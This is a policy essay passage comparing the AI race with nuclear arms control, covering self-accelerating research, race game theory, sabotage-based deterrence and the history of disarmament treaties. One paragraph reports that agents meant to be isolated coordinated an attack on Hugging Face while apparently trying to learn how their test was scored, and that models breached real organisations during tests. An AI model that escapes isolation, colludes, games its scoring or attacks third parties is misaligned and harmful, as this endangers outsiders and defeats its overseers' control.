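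Suppose instead that the follower gets the same boost four months later, when it reaches the level at which the leader got it. The gap widens from a factor of 2 to a factor of 4 and then stops growing. A follower that can copy the leader is in this second case. The gap keeps widening only if something stops the follower from getting the boost, or if each new generation of models speeds up research more than the last.

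### Whether AI progress is speeding itself up

Cunningham and colleagues ask whether AI has reached what they call self-sustaining acceleration, in which progress keeps getting faster even if developers hire no more researchers and buy no more chips. Better methods produce more capable models, which then help find better methods. This loop may still die out, because each improvement tends to be harder to find than the last.

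They multiply three quantities, and progress accelerates by itself if the product is greater than one:

- The return to research is the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. They estimate that both have roughly tripled each year, so they set it at 1.
- The response of capability to better methods is about 6.5, which means that tripling efficiency adds about seven points to Epoch's index.
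- The response of research effort to capability is the least certain. It is the proportional increase in effective research effort from one more point on the index.

The third quantity therefore has to exceed 1 ÷ 6.5, or about 0.15. To keep progress steady, developers have had to triple their research effort for each tripling of efficiency. One tripling of efficiency adds seven points, so for AI to supply that effort alone, those seven points have to triple research effort again, or raise it by about 15 per cent a point.

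Cunningham and colleagues roughly estimate the actual figure at 9 per cent a point. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025. Anthropic's engineers, surveyed for the system card of a later model, Claude Mythos Preview, said that Claude made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points works out to about 9 per cent a point, compounded. Reaching the threshold would have taken roughly a ninefold gain. Cunningham and colleagues think even fourfold is very likely an overestimate. METR's survey of technical workers found gains of 1.4 to 2 times, and a twofold gain would be only about 4 per cent a point.

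The conclusion that AI is below the threshold is less secure than it looks from these numbers. The paper also lists an estimate that methods improve tenfold a year. With that figure and everything else unchanged, the threshold falls to about 7 per cent, below the 9 per cent estimate. However, research effort has probably been growing faster too, which would raise the threshold again. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing power used to run models for internal coding had grown 100-fold in six months.

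Anthropic's own measurements suggest a stronger loop. In a test of research decisions, Mythos Preview beat human researchers 64 per cent of the time in April 2026, compared with 50 per cent for Claude models released in 2025. Anthropic also says each of its engineers was merging about eight times as many lines of code a day by the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. These figures come from a company that sells the model, and more code does not mean proportionately more discoveries. Still, AI is very likely contributing more to research than it did two years earlier.

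The best reason to doubt a runaway lead is that research needs experiments, which require chips. According to one estimate that Cunningham and colleagues cite, only 10 per cent of the computing power that OpenAI used for research and development in 2024 went on final training runs. Most of the rest went on experiments. A model that generates ten times as many ideas will not produce ten times as much progress if the company can test only twice as many.

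The steps that AI doesn't automate can also limit progress. If two steps each account for half the cost of training a model, and AI makes one of them free, the total cost falls by only half. Cunningham and colleagues call this kind of limited burst of progress a growth spurt. They also think that AI progress may speed up in areas where computers can easily check the answers, such as software and mathematics, well before it does in messier work. A country could then be far ahead in writing algorithms but only modestly ahead in running an army.

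The most serious way to repair the argument is to say that AI progress compounds, but the evidence suggests that this compounding is not yet self-sustaining. The repaired argument also depends more on chips being scarce than on know-how spreading easily, since a stolen automated researcher is of limited use without chips. Falling behind in AI could become worse than nuclear inferiority if progress became self-sustaining while chips remained hard to get. This claim is much narrower than the original, and the premise about know-how does not support it.

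### The danger of racing itself

People who fear falling behind usually recommend going faster. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) describes and disputes their argument that a stronger country can deter its enemies and get its way without fighting, and that safety checks that slow it down therefore leave it exposed. But haste can cause a disaster for both sides.

Nuclear history has examples of the United States accepting a risk of disaster to guard against a rival. In 1942 the physicist Edward Teller raised the possibility that a nuclear explosion might set fire to the atmosphere or the oceans. Other physicists later found flaws in his calculations, but some worry remained until the first test in 1945. The physicists continued their work partly because the United States feared a German bomb. President Eisenhower later authorised American commanders in Europe to use nuclear weapons if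 Soviet forces invaded. He wanted to make the defence more reliable, although he knew that someone down the chain of command might do "something foolish".

*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) uses these cases to introduce a mathematical model of two states racing to deploy a risky technology. Each state learns more about the technology over time, partly by luck, so the one behind may catch up. In every period, each state can wait, deploy a safer but weaker version, or deploy a stronger version that is more likely to win the race but also to harm both states.

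Whether a close race is safer depends on how capable the laggard is and how hostile the two states are. A laggard that is far behind gives up, and one that is only moderately hostile does not think victory worth the risk. In both cases the danger rises if the laggard catches up. But a hostile laggard that is fairly close is tempted to cut corners because doing so could let it win, so the danger falls if it catches up. The draft compares this to a foot race, in which the runners most tempted to cheat are those who are behind but still close enough to win.

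The United States and China seem to fit this case, because they are hostile and their best AI systems are only months apart. If so, export controls that keep China slightly behind could encourage it to take risks, while controls that kept it far behind might not. The model cannot establish how large the gap would need to be, and it treats each country as a single decision-maker, although a dozen competing companies are developing the technology.

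In the model, safety research can also increase the overall risk. A safer design makes any given version of the technology less dangerous, but it may lead a state to deploy a more powerful version that it would otherwise not have deployed. The risk from the more powerful version can outweigh the safety gain while the technology is still quite dangerous. Beyond a certain level of safety, further improvements reduce the overall risk, and that level is lower when the states are more hostile.

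Some experimental evidence suggests that falling behind makes people reckless. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), players who lagged in a simplified race were more likely to choose the option labelled "Unsafe". They also responded to their opponent's last move, and their general appetite for risk was not enough to explain their behaviour. Governments have more time and advice than players in an experiment, but they also have more to lose. In the model presented in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023), races are usually more dangerous when a small lead greatly improves the chance of winning. If this is right, officials who convince their rivals that the AI race is winner-takes-all may make it more dangerous.

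In the RAND and Perry World House collection, Sarah Kreps argues that the greatest danger is a long period in which governments cannot tell how close their rivals are to AGI, and that a faster, more open race could shorten it. Miles Brundage argues, however, that fierce competition already leads companies to cut corners on safety and security. His account seems more realistic, because the openness Kreps wants is one of the first things competition tends to destroy. Leading companies have already stopped publishing most of their methods.

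In July 2026, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. METR investigated and reported in August that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack. The agents seem mainly to have been trying to work out how their test was scored. Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured tests, Anadolu Agency reported at the end of July.

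Competition may not have caused these incidents, since a company without rivals can also set up a test badly. But they happened at two of the leading laboratories, in some cases with models that were not yet on sale. Whoever leads in AI is the first to handle systems that nobody has learned to contain. American nuclear designers had accidents too, but unlike these models, their warheads could not break into other people's computers.

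### Prisoner's dilemma or chicken

Writers on the AI race often call it a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, although both would do better if neither defected than if both did. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) analyzes when this description is accurate. In its model, two countries each choose a normal pace or a faster, riskier one. The first to build AGI gets a large prize, and the other gets a smaller one from using the technology later. If either country chooses the faster pace, the model lowers both countries' payoffs to account for the added risk of catastrophe.

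Suppose the first prize is worth 10, the second prize is worth 2, and the added risk lowers a country's payoff by 1. Two countries that make the same choice have equal chances of winning, but a country that holds back has a 25 per cent chance against one that races. If Country 1 races and Country 2 holds back, Country 1's expected payoff is 0.75 × 10 + 0.25 × 2 − 1 = 7. The other entries are calculated in the same way, and each lists Country 1's payoff first.

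| Prisoner's dilemma | Country 2 holds back | Country 2 races |
|---|---|---|
| **Country 1 holds back** | 6, 6 | 3, 7 |
| **Country 1 races** | 7, 3 | 5, 5 |

Racing is better for each country whatever the other does, so both race and get 5 when they could have had 6. If the harm from added risk is 4, racing against a cautious rival brings only 4, less than the 6 from mutual restraint. Each country will then hold back if it trusts the other to do the same, but will still race if it expects its rival to. Abraham and colleagues call this a coordination game and argue that a shared view of the risks, with ways to check on each other, could make restraint stable.

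If AI know-how spreads easily, that is also a reason to race less, at least for countries that fear losing the race more than they fear terrorists with copied models. The second prize is worth more if the loser can soon copy the winner's AGI. If that prize rises from 2 to 7 and the cost returns to 1, racing against a cautious rival yields 8.25, while mutual restraint yields 8.5.

Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, reaches a gloomier conclusion because he assumes that the race has already begun. The right-hand column of the table shows the basic idea. Once Country 2 is racing, Country 1 gains 2 by racing too. A worse catastrophe would lower both of Country 1's payoffs equally, so it would still gain 2 by racing. Tan uses the term "suicide region" for the conditions under which rational states deploy AI even though they expect a net loss. He proposes making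 developers liable for the damage they risk or requiring the winner to share the prize.

His result relies on two strong assumptions. The first is that the country that comes second gets almost nothing, which is hard to reconcile with easy copying. The second is that a country does not make itself safer by waiting, which is false if two reckless racers are much more dangerous than one. Suppose one racer lowers each country's payoff by 1, as before, but two racers together lower it by 8. Only the bottom right entry changes, and the game becomes chicken.

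| Chicken | Country 2 holds back | Country 2 races |
|---|---|---|
| **Country 1 holds back** | 6, 6 | 3, 7 |
| **Country 1 races** | 7, 3 | −2, −2 |

The columnist Kluth, in *The AI panic needs some nuclear metaphors*, thinks the game of chicken describes AI better than the prisoner's dilemma does. In chicken, two drivers speed towards each other and the one who swerves loses face. Each wants the other to swerve, but would much rather swerve than crash. Kluth borrows an image from the game theorist Thomas Schelling, of two enemies holding matches in a room full of petrol. Neither can sensibly threaten to burn down the room, but each can behave recklessly enough to frighten the other, and an accident could kill them both.

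A country that fears falling behind should act differently in the two games. In the prisoner's dilemma it should race, because 5 is better than 3. In chicken it should hold back if it is sure that its rival will race, because 3 is much better than −2. Which game fits depends on how the catastrophe would happen. If one careless developer can lose control of a superintelligence, a second careless developer may add little to the danger, as in the prisoner's dilemma. A war that starts because two governments frighten each other requires both of them, as in chicken. Officials who say that losing to China would be the worst possible outcome are assuming that the result of both countries racing, in the bottom right corner, could not be worse, and few of them argue for that assumption.

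Playing the game repeatedly can help countries hold back, because each can punish the other for racing. But AGI would end the game, so the threat of future punishment deters less as AGI gets closer. Abraham and colleagues find that restraint is easier to maintain when AGI is unlikely to arrive in any one round.

### Deterring a bid for dominance

The nuclear powers avoided war with each other partly because each could retaliate. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, former Google CEO Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang propose a counterpart for AI called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. They think any great power would sabotage a rival's project before it produced a superintelligence that could dominate it, and that no government would try to build such a system because every government knows this.

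Sabotage could begin with cyberattacks on the data centres where a rival trains its models. IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* lists physical strikes on computing and power facilities as possible next steps. TIME's *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI* presents threats of sabotage as a successor to mutually assured destruction and suggests that Washington, Beijing and Moscow would each have reason to make them. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, argue that states are likely to consider sabotage anyway, and that governments need stabilising measures to turn that impulse into deterrence.

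If MAIM worked, falling behind would be much less dangerous. A laggard would only need to be able to wreck the leader's training run, not match its model, much as a state with few warheads needs only enough of them to survive an attack. But mutually assured destruction threatens punishment after an attack, whereas MAIM requires a state to act before its rival finishes training, so the state has to know when to act.

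AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that governments would find this harder than the proposal suggests, and Rehman also doubts that superintelligence would leave a visible trace. A government may act too late if it waits for clear evidence, or attack a harmless project if it acts on suspicion. It also has to judge what the finished system would do, and *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) concludes that the effects of superintelligence on international relations are very hard to predict.

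Karl Mueller, writing in the RAND and Perry World House collection, points out that leaders will act on what they believe about AI, whether or not it is true. If they wrongly think a rival is about to gain the power to disarm them, they may strike. He also notes that victims may not be able to tell who carried out a cyberattack or an assassination, which makes it hard to deter saboteurs by threatening punishment. Bombing a data centre would leave less doubt about who was responsible, but it would be an attack on the territory of a nuclear power.

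*The Nuclear Fallacy*, an article published in January 2026 by the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, rejects the whole comparison with nuclear deterrence, making much the same case as Tan's paper. It argues that the Cold War stayed cold because neither superpower could stop the other from retaliating, whereas the first country to build AGI could prevent retaliation by locking its rival out of the rival's own networks. Each side would therefore hurry to deploy an unsafe system before the other did, and more chips and bigger models would only make that happen sooner.

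The article does not mention MAIM and doesn't quite refute it. Its argument is about what a country can do after its rival has won the race, while Hendrycks and colleagues want to stop anyone from winning. It also assumes that AGI could disable a nuclear deterrent, which Fearon denies. But it identifies a serious weakness in any plan to deter by sabotage. A government that expects its rival to attack its data centres has a reason to finish sooner and to hide its work, and both make the rival more nervous.

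The ease with which AI spreads also weakens the case for MAIM. A cyberattack can ruin a training run, but it doesn't remove weights that the developer has already copied to other sites. Sabotage works best against a project that still needs one enormous data centre for several more months, so MAIM is most plausible when building AI resembles enriching uranium. It is least plausible once a dangerous model has been trained and can be copied as a file.

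## What nuclear disarmament has achieved

States have made deep cuts to their nuclear arsenals, but some of the largest took place without any outside checks. People also often credit disarmament with the results of other kinds of agreement. Both facts complicate the claim that AI restriction cannot match nuclear disarmament, because that claim assumes states have disarmed in ways that others could check.

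### Four kinds of agreement

The clearest nuclear example of disarmament in the strict sense is the 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, under which the United States and the Soviet Union destroyed all their ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. New START was arms control, since it let the United States and Russia each deploy up to 1,550 strategic warheads, the ones that long-range missiles and bombers carry.

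The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 bars members without nuclear weapons from acquiring them. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 would ban all nuclear explosions, regardless of how many weapons a state owns, but it has never entered into force. Nine of the 44 named states that must ratify it, including the United States, China and Russia, have either never done so or have withdrawn their ratification.

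| Approach | Example | What the parties gave up | What they kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disarmament | INF Treaty, 1987 | all ground-launched missiles of intermediate range | the warheads from those missiles, and all other nuclear weapons |
| Arms control | New START, 2010 | deployed strategic warheads above 1,550 each | everything up to that limit, and any number in storage |
| Non-proliferation | Non-Proliferation Treaty, 1968 | for most members, the right to build nuclear weapons | for five members, their arsenals |
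| Test ban | Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, 1996 | test explosions | their warheads, and the right to build more |

People who cite nuclear history as a model for AI rarely propose disarmament. The *Foreign Affairs* essay on the nuclear analogy, in Minval's translation, describes three kinds of proposal. Haydn Belfield, a researcher at Google DeepMind, has suggested an AI version of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which only states with good enough domestic regulation could own powerful chips. Others, including Sam Altman, favour an inspectorate like the IAEA. A third group would use Cold War-style arms control and mutual vulnerability to stabilise the race between the United States and China.

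Gibbons, in her War on the Rocks article, also finds people turning to the Non-Proliferation Treaty and the IAEA for ideas. Horowitz and Kahn's essay in AI Frontiers opens with Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, answering a question about Robert Oppenheimer by calling for an international institution like the IAEA.

None of these proposals would require anyone to give up the AI they already have. The objection that nobody could disarm AI therefore matters mainly for the few people who want existing systems destroyed, and for anyone who cites the fall in warhead numbers as proof that rivals can reverse a race.

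### From 70,300 warheads to 12,187

The number of nuclear warheads in the world peaked at about 70,300 in 1986. By early 2026 it had fallen 83 per cent to 12,187, according to *Status of World Nuclear Forces* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2025), a count they update for the Federation of American Scientists. *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, 2026) gives the same total, but Kristensen and Korda produce both counts, so the second does not independently confirm the first.

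| Country | Available to the military | Retired, awaiting dismantling | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russia | 4,400 | 1,020 | 5,420 |
| United States | 3,700 | 1,342 | 5,042 |
| China | 620 | 0 | 620 |
| France | 290 | 80 | 370 |
| United Kingdom | 225 | 0 | 225 |
| India | 190 | 0 | 190 |
| Pakistan | 170 | 0 | 170 |
| Israel | 90 | 0 | 90 |
| North Korea | 60 | 0 | 60 |
| World | 9,745 | 2,442 | 12,187 |

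Most of these governments publish almost nothing about their stockpiles, so the figures are estimates. The American figure is the most reliable, because the US government declassified its total as of September 2023. The Israeli figure is among the least reliable, because Israel does not officially admit to having nuclear weapons.

Treaties get much of the credit for the decline. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Nuclear Weapons Without Limits* (2026) argues that arms control made the enormous US and Russian cuts possible. Kristensen and colleagues complain that officials often credit current or recent agreements for the reduction, even though most of it happened in the 1990s.

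Even the treaties of the 1990s seem to explain only part of the reduction, because the first to require deep cuts in long-range forces, START I, did not enter into force until December 1994. By then the United States had halved its stockpile, from about 22,200 warheads in 1989 to about 11,000, according to figures it later declassified. Many of these cuts followed promises that the American and Soviet presidents made outside any treaty. In September 1991 George H. W. Bush announced that the United States would bring home nearly all its short-range nuclear weapons and destroy many of them. Mikhail Gorbachev made a similar promise eight days later. The Soviet Union was collapsing, and both men worried about who might end up with its warheads. They did not agree on any inspections, and outsiders still do not know exactly how many weapons Russia destroyed.

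Treaties probably still helped. The United States and the Soviet Union had signed START I that July, so each could expect limits on the weapons it feared most. The treaties between them covered missiles, bombers and deployed warheads, but none has required either country to dismantle a warhead. The most dramatic cuts therefore show that states sometimes disarm when they no longer want the weapons, but they are weak evidence that states disarm when others can verify it.

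Dismantling a warhead also leaves its valuable part, the plutonium core, intact. Kristensen and colleagues estimate that the United States stores roughly 20,000 cores from dismantled weapons at a plant in Texas. Russia disposed of much of its highly enriched uranium more permanently. Between 1993 and 2013 it diluted 500 tonnes, enough for roughly 20,000 warheads, and sold it to the United States as fuel for power stations.

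The long decline is almost over. The total still falls each year, but only because Russia and the United States are dismantling weapons they retired long ago. *World nuclear forces* (Kristensen and Korda, 2026) reports that the number available for military use rose by about 130 in 2025. Russia dismantles an estimated 50 to 200 warheads a year, so its retired stock could last five to 20 years. SIPRI expects the world total to start rising in the coming years as new deployments overtake dismantling.

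### The missiles of the INF Treaty

In the late 1970s the Soviet Union began deploying the SS-20, a mobile missile with three warheads that could reach any capital in Western Europe. NATO decided in 1979 to station new American missiles in Europe while offering to negotiate. Two years later Ronald Reagan proposed that both sides give up such missiles. Many people thought he chose this proposal because the Soviets were sure to refuse, and at first they did. Soviet negotiators walked out in November 1983, when the first American missiles arrived. Mikhail Gorbachev came to power in 1985, and in December 1987 he and Reagan signed a treaty banning these missiles.

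By the deadline of June 1991, the two countries had destroyed 2,692 missiles. Crews burned the rocket motors, blew up missiles, crushed the stages or cut up the launchers while inspectors from the other side watched. The Soviet Union got rid of some of its SS-20s by firing them. To reach the same result, the Soviet Union had to destroy 1,846 missiles and the United States 846, and the agreement would hardly have been possible if each had insisted on equal cuts.

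The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty achieved real disarmament, but only of missiles. Each side could remove a missile's nuclear warhead and guidance system before destroying the rest. These missiles were also much easier to give up because both sides could still hit the same targets with missiles launched from submarines, aircraft and their own territory.

The treaty lasted 31 years. The United States withdrew in August 2019 after accusing Russia of developing a cruise missile with a forbidden range, which Russia denied. American officials also objected that China, which had never joined, could build such missiles without limit. Russia has since attacked Ukraine with the Oreshnik, a new intermediate-range missile that can carry nuclear or conventional warheads. SIPRI reports that Russia did so most recently in May 2026, with conventional warheads, and has started building a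 base for the missile in Belarus.

### South Africa's six bombs

South Africa is the only country that has built its own nuclear weapons and then given them up. By 1989 it had six bombs of the simple kind that destroyed Hiroshima, in which a gun barrel fires one piece of highly enriched uranium into another. It was working on a seventh. The dismantling went as follows:

1. F. W. de Klerk became president in September 1989 and soon decided to end the programme. On 1 February 1990 operators shut down the plant that had enriched the uranium.
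2. Later that month de Klerk gave written orders to dismantle the bombs.
3. From the middle of 1990 technicians took them apart one at a time, melted down the uranium and returned it to the state's atomic energy corporation. They finished in September 1991.
4. South Africa joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in July 1991 as a state without nuclear weapons. It accepted IAEA inspections that September, still without admitting that it had ever had a bomb.
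5. Officials shredded the blueprints and most of the other technical documents.
6. In March 1993 de Klerk told parliament what the country had built and destroyed. IAEA inspectors then compared the plant's records with the uranium that remained, and watched workers fill in two test shafts in the Kalahari Desert.

South Africa disarmed in secret and let outsiders reconstruct what had happened only afterwards. Inspections therefore made its disarmament believable but did not make the decision possible. The country kept the uranium under IAEA safeguards and still has enough for several bombs.

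De Klerk had reasons for giving up South Africa's nuclear weapons that few other leaders share. The threat he feared most was receding as Cuban troops left Angola and Namibia became independent, and he wanted to end South Africa's isolation. Many people suspect that his government also did not want to leave a nuclear arsenal to a black-majority government. No rival was aiming nuclear weapons at South Africa, and no other country had to give up anything in return. The case is therefore a poor guide to how two hostile countries could disarm together, but it does show that a state may give up its nuclear weapons.

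### The warheads left in Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan

When the Soviet Union broke up in December 1991, three of the new states besides Russia had long-range nuclear weapons on their territory. They also had thousands of short-range ones, which the former Soviet army had moved to Russia by May 1992.

| Country | Strategic warheads, about | Last warhead left |
|---|---|---|
| Kazakhstan | 1,400 | April 1995 |
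| Ukraine | 1,900 | June 1996 |
| Belarus | 80 | November 1996 |

Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine all joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty as states without nuclear weapons and sent the Soviet warheads on their territory to Russia. Ukraine bargained hardest, and in January 1994 Russia promised to supply fuel for Ukraine's nuclear power stations in exchange for the uranium in the warheads. The United States helped to pay for dismantling the missiles and silos. In the Budapest Memorandum that December, Russia, the United States and Britain promised to respect Ukraine's borders and not to use force against it, but they did not commit to defend Ukraine if one of them broke the promise.

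Russia seized Crimea in 2014 and invaded the rest of Ukraine in 2022. Many Ukrainians now think giving up the warheads was a terrible mistake. Bill Clinton, who had pressed Ukraine to do it, said in 2023 that he regretted his part. The political scientist John Mearsheimer had argued in 1993 that Ukraine should keep a nuclear deterrent because it would be exposed to Russia without one.

Ukraine may not have had a deterrent to keep. Russia held the launch codes, and Ukraine had no plant to make fissile material or replace ageing warheads. Ukrainian engineers had built some of the missiles and might in time have taken control of the weapons. But Ukraine was nearly bankrupt and would have had to defy both the United States and Russia. Russia might have attacked before Ukraine gained control.

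Removing Soviet nuclear weapons from Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan worked very well as non-proliferation, since three countries that could have become nuclear powers did not. It achieved less as disarmament, because the warheads went to Russia, though Russia later dismantled many of them. The security promises that Ukraine received in return failed completely. A government considering whether to give up a powerful technology in exchange for promises will probably remember that failure best. Belarus has since reversed its position, and SIPRI notes that both Belarus and Russia have repeatedly claimed that Russian nuclear weapons are now deployed there.

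### Why the Baruch Plan failed

The United States made the most ambitious disarmament proposal of the nuclear age when it alone had the bomb. Bernard Baruch, a financier whom Truman had appointed as his negotiator, presented it to the United Nations in June 1946. Under the plan, an international authority would own or manage all uranium mines and every plant that could produce fissile material, license less dangerous nuclear work, and have the right to inspect any country. The Security Council would punish violators, and no permanent member could veto the punishment. The United States would stop making bombs and dispose of its stock only once the controls were working.

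The Soviet Union objected to nearly all of this. It expected the United States and its allies to control the authority, which would have had free access to Soviet industry. The veto was its only protection in a Security Council where it was usually outvoted. Above all, it would have had to open its territory and give up its bomb project first, while the United States kept its weapons and know-how for a period that Washington would largely determine. Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, proposed instead that all countries first ban atomic weapons and destroy existing ones within three months, then discuss controls.

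Each plan required the other side to take the larger risk first. The Americans doubted that the Soviet Union would accept inspections once the bombs were gone, while the Soviets doubted that the United States would ever give up its bombs. The UN Atomic Energy Commission approved the American plan in December 1946 by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the plan could not work without Soviet consent.

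The Baruch Plan might have failed even with better terms. Stalin had ordered a crash programme in August 1945 and was unlikely to stop before he had a bomb. The Americans were not wholly committed to the plan either, and tested two bombs at Bikini Atoll within weeks of Baruch's speech. In their 2021 history of the plan, Waqar Zaidi and Allan Dafoe conclude that radical schemes for international control can win broad support, but that this support can be tenuous and cynical.

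### Why later limits succeeded

By the time the superpowers finished negotiating the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1968, both had a second-strike capability. Writers who draw lessons for AI from this history, including Zaidi and Dafoe, and Boudreaux et al. (2025), contrast the Baruch Plan with the agreements reached after both sides became vulnerable. Since neither country could win by racing, each had less to lose by stopping. The United States also no longer had a monopoly to protect, and the Soviet Union no longer had to negotiate from a weaker position.

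The treaty is an awkward example of this because it demanded so little of the superpowers. They could keep their nuclear weapons, while countries without them had to agree not to acquire any. Even so, the superpowers were slow to agree on terms, partly because of a long dispute over an American plan for a nuclear-armed fleet with NATO crews. Moscow feared the plan would give West Germany some control over nuclear weapons. Washington dropped it, and the two governments submitted matching drafts of the treaty in August 1967.

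The 1972 agreements are better evidence, because in them the superpowers accepted limits on their own missiles and missile defences. But mutual vulnerability cannot be the whole explanation, since the two countries were just as vulnerable to each other in 1983, when the talks on intermediate-range missiles collapsed, as in 1987, when they agreed to scrap them. The main change between those years was in the Soviet leadership. Mutual vulnerability seems to have made limits tolerable, but leaders still had to choose to agree to them.

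This history suggests that rivals may not agree to limit AI until both believe that further racing is pointless. A government that expects its next model to bring lasting dominance is in roughly the American position of 1946, and its rival is in roughly the Soviet one. Neither yet sees racing as pointless. If there is no level of AI capability that governments would consider enough, they may never see it that way, and an agreement would have to rest on a shared fear of the technology itself.

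### The bargain in the Non-Proliferation Treaty

The treaty offers states without nuclear weapons help with civilian nuclear technology and a promise by the nuclear powers to disarm. Only the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China count as nuclear states under the treaty, because they had exploded a bomb before 1967. Article VI commits every member to negotiate in good faith on ending the arms race "at an early date" and on nuclear disarmament.

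The disarmament clause of the Non-Proliferation Treaty sets no timetable, numerical targets or penalties. The International Court of Justice advised in 1996 that states must conclude disarmament negotiations as well as pursue them, but it set no date either. Kristensen and colleagues judge that the nuclear states plan to keep large arsenals indefinitely, which conflicts with the treaty's aim and spirit. States without nuclear weapons have done far better at keeping their promise not to acquire them. The treaty has 191 parties, and North Korea is the only one that has announced its withdrawal and built a bomb. India, Pakistan and Israel, which also have nuclear weapons, never joined.

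Frustration with Article VI led 122 states to adopt the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons in 2017. The treaty, which entered into force in 2021, bans members from having, making, using or threatening to use nuclear weapons. It is the only global treaty for nuclear disarmament in the strict sense. South Africa and Kazakhstan have joined, but no NATO member has. No country with nuclear weapons has joined either, so the members have none to dismantle.

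The members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty review it every five years, and in May 2026 they failed to agree on a final document for the third time in a row. *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (Flatoff and Kimball, 2026) attributes the failure largely to one sentence, which said that Iran could never seek, develop or acquire nuclear weapons. According to diplomats interviewed for the article, the United States insisted on keeping the sentence. Iran refused to accept it, and objected that the draft no longer condemned the American and Israeli attacks on its nuclear sites. The conference president, Do Hung Viet, saw that there was no consensus and did not put the document forward.

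Agreement would not have achieved much for disarmament, because the nuclear powers had already weakened the text. Flatoff and Kimball describe the five powers working together to remove specific commitments, even as they quarrelled about almost everything else. According to the United Nations' account of the closing session, *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026), the text had lost the first draft's references to the urgency of disarmament, a successor to New START, a pledge not to use nuclear weapons first, and a halt to producing fissile material. It had also lost passages on keeping nuclear weapons under human control and on the risks of emerging technologies.

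Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's head of disarmament affairs, pointed out that the legal obligations remain in force whether or not a conference agrees on a document. She also told the nuclear states that they would be wrong to expect others to meet their obligations if they ignored their own. Her warning may be reasonable, but the treaty has survived more than 50 years of slow progress on disarmament by the nuclear states, and most members have better reasons than Article VI for not wanting a bomb. The next review is due in 2031.

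### After New START

New START expired in February 2026, and nothing replaced it. Besides limiting warheads, it had capped each side at 700 deployed missiles and bombers, and at 800 launchers and bombers, deployed or not. The United States was within the limits in March 2023, when it declared 1,419 warheads on 662 missiles and bombers, according to the Arms Control Association's country-by-country fact sheet *Nuclear Weapons*. The treaty counted each bomber as one warhead, regardless of how many it could carry. Kristensen and colleagues instead count the bombs stored at bomber bases, which is one reason their figure for deployed US strategic warheads is higher, at 1,670.

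Russia offered to keep to the warhead limits for another year if the United States did the same, but says it got no answer, according to the Vietnamese news site VietNamNet's *Nga cảnh báo về khoảng trống nguy hiểm trong kiểm soát*. The Trump administration wants any new treaty to include China. On 19 October 2026, Trump said he was ready to discuss disarmament with Vladimir Putin and Xi Jinping at a possible meeting in China the following month. The Kremlin replied that future talks would also have to take account of the British and French arsenals.

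China was still resisting a three-way treaty in mid-November, according to Outlook India's *Can Trump Bring China and Russia Together for a New Nuclear Arms* (2026), which pointed to China's much smaller arsenal. Kristensen and colleagues think that China has about 34 warheads deployed. A treaty that gave China the limit New START set for the United States and Russia would let it deploy 45 times as many. No Chinese government is likely to sign a treaty that froze its arsenal at the present level, because that would make American and Russian superiority permanent.

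By December, China, Russia and the United States had settled on a more modest plan to hold talks on reducing nuclear risks, according to the Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026). Risk reduction usually means measures such as hotlines and advance notice of missile tests. These can prevent a war that nobody wants, but they do not limit anyone's weapons.

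Meanwhile the arsenals are growing. China has loaded hundreds of missiles into new silos and in July 2026 tested a missile over the Pacific for only the third time. President Emmanuel Macron announced in March that France would enlarge its arsenal and stop publishing its size. The official declarations from which outsiders learned about American and Russian forces ended with New START, although the two countries had already stopped exchanging the data in 2023.

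Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026) casts doubt on whether anyone can rebuild the old treaty system in a world with three major nuclear powers. It describes better prospects for agreements about the use of AI in nuclear forces. Joe Biden and Xi Jinping set a small precedent in November 2024, when they agreed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The agreement didn't require either country to give up any weapons, which may be why the two leaders could reach it.

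### Whether the analogy flatters nuclear governance

The *Foreign Affairs* essay argues that people who want to copy nuclear governance have too high an opinion of it. The usual story credits treaties and inspectors with keeping the number of nuclear states down to nine. The essay, which Digi24's *„Norocul se poate epuiza”. Bomba atomică nu este un model pentru guvernarea* also retells in Romanian, gives other reasons for most of the cases in which a country gave up a weapon or stopped trying to build one:

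- South Korea and Taiwan stopped under heavy American pressure, which combined security guarantees and access to markets with threats to cut off military support.
- Israeli air strikes destroyed the Iraqi and Syrian programmes, and Libya gave in to long American and British pressure.
- Sweden and Switzerland found the bomb too expensive.
- Argentina and Brazil changed course after they became democracies and turned to cooperation with their neighbours.

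India, Israel, Pakistan and North Korea were determined to build nuclear weapons and could withstand the pressure not to, and all four succeeded. Even China and France, which the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises as nuclear powers, did not join it until 1992.

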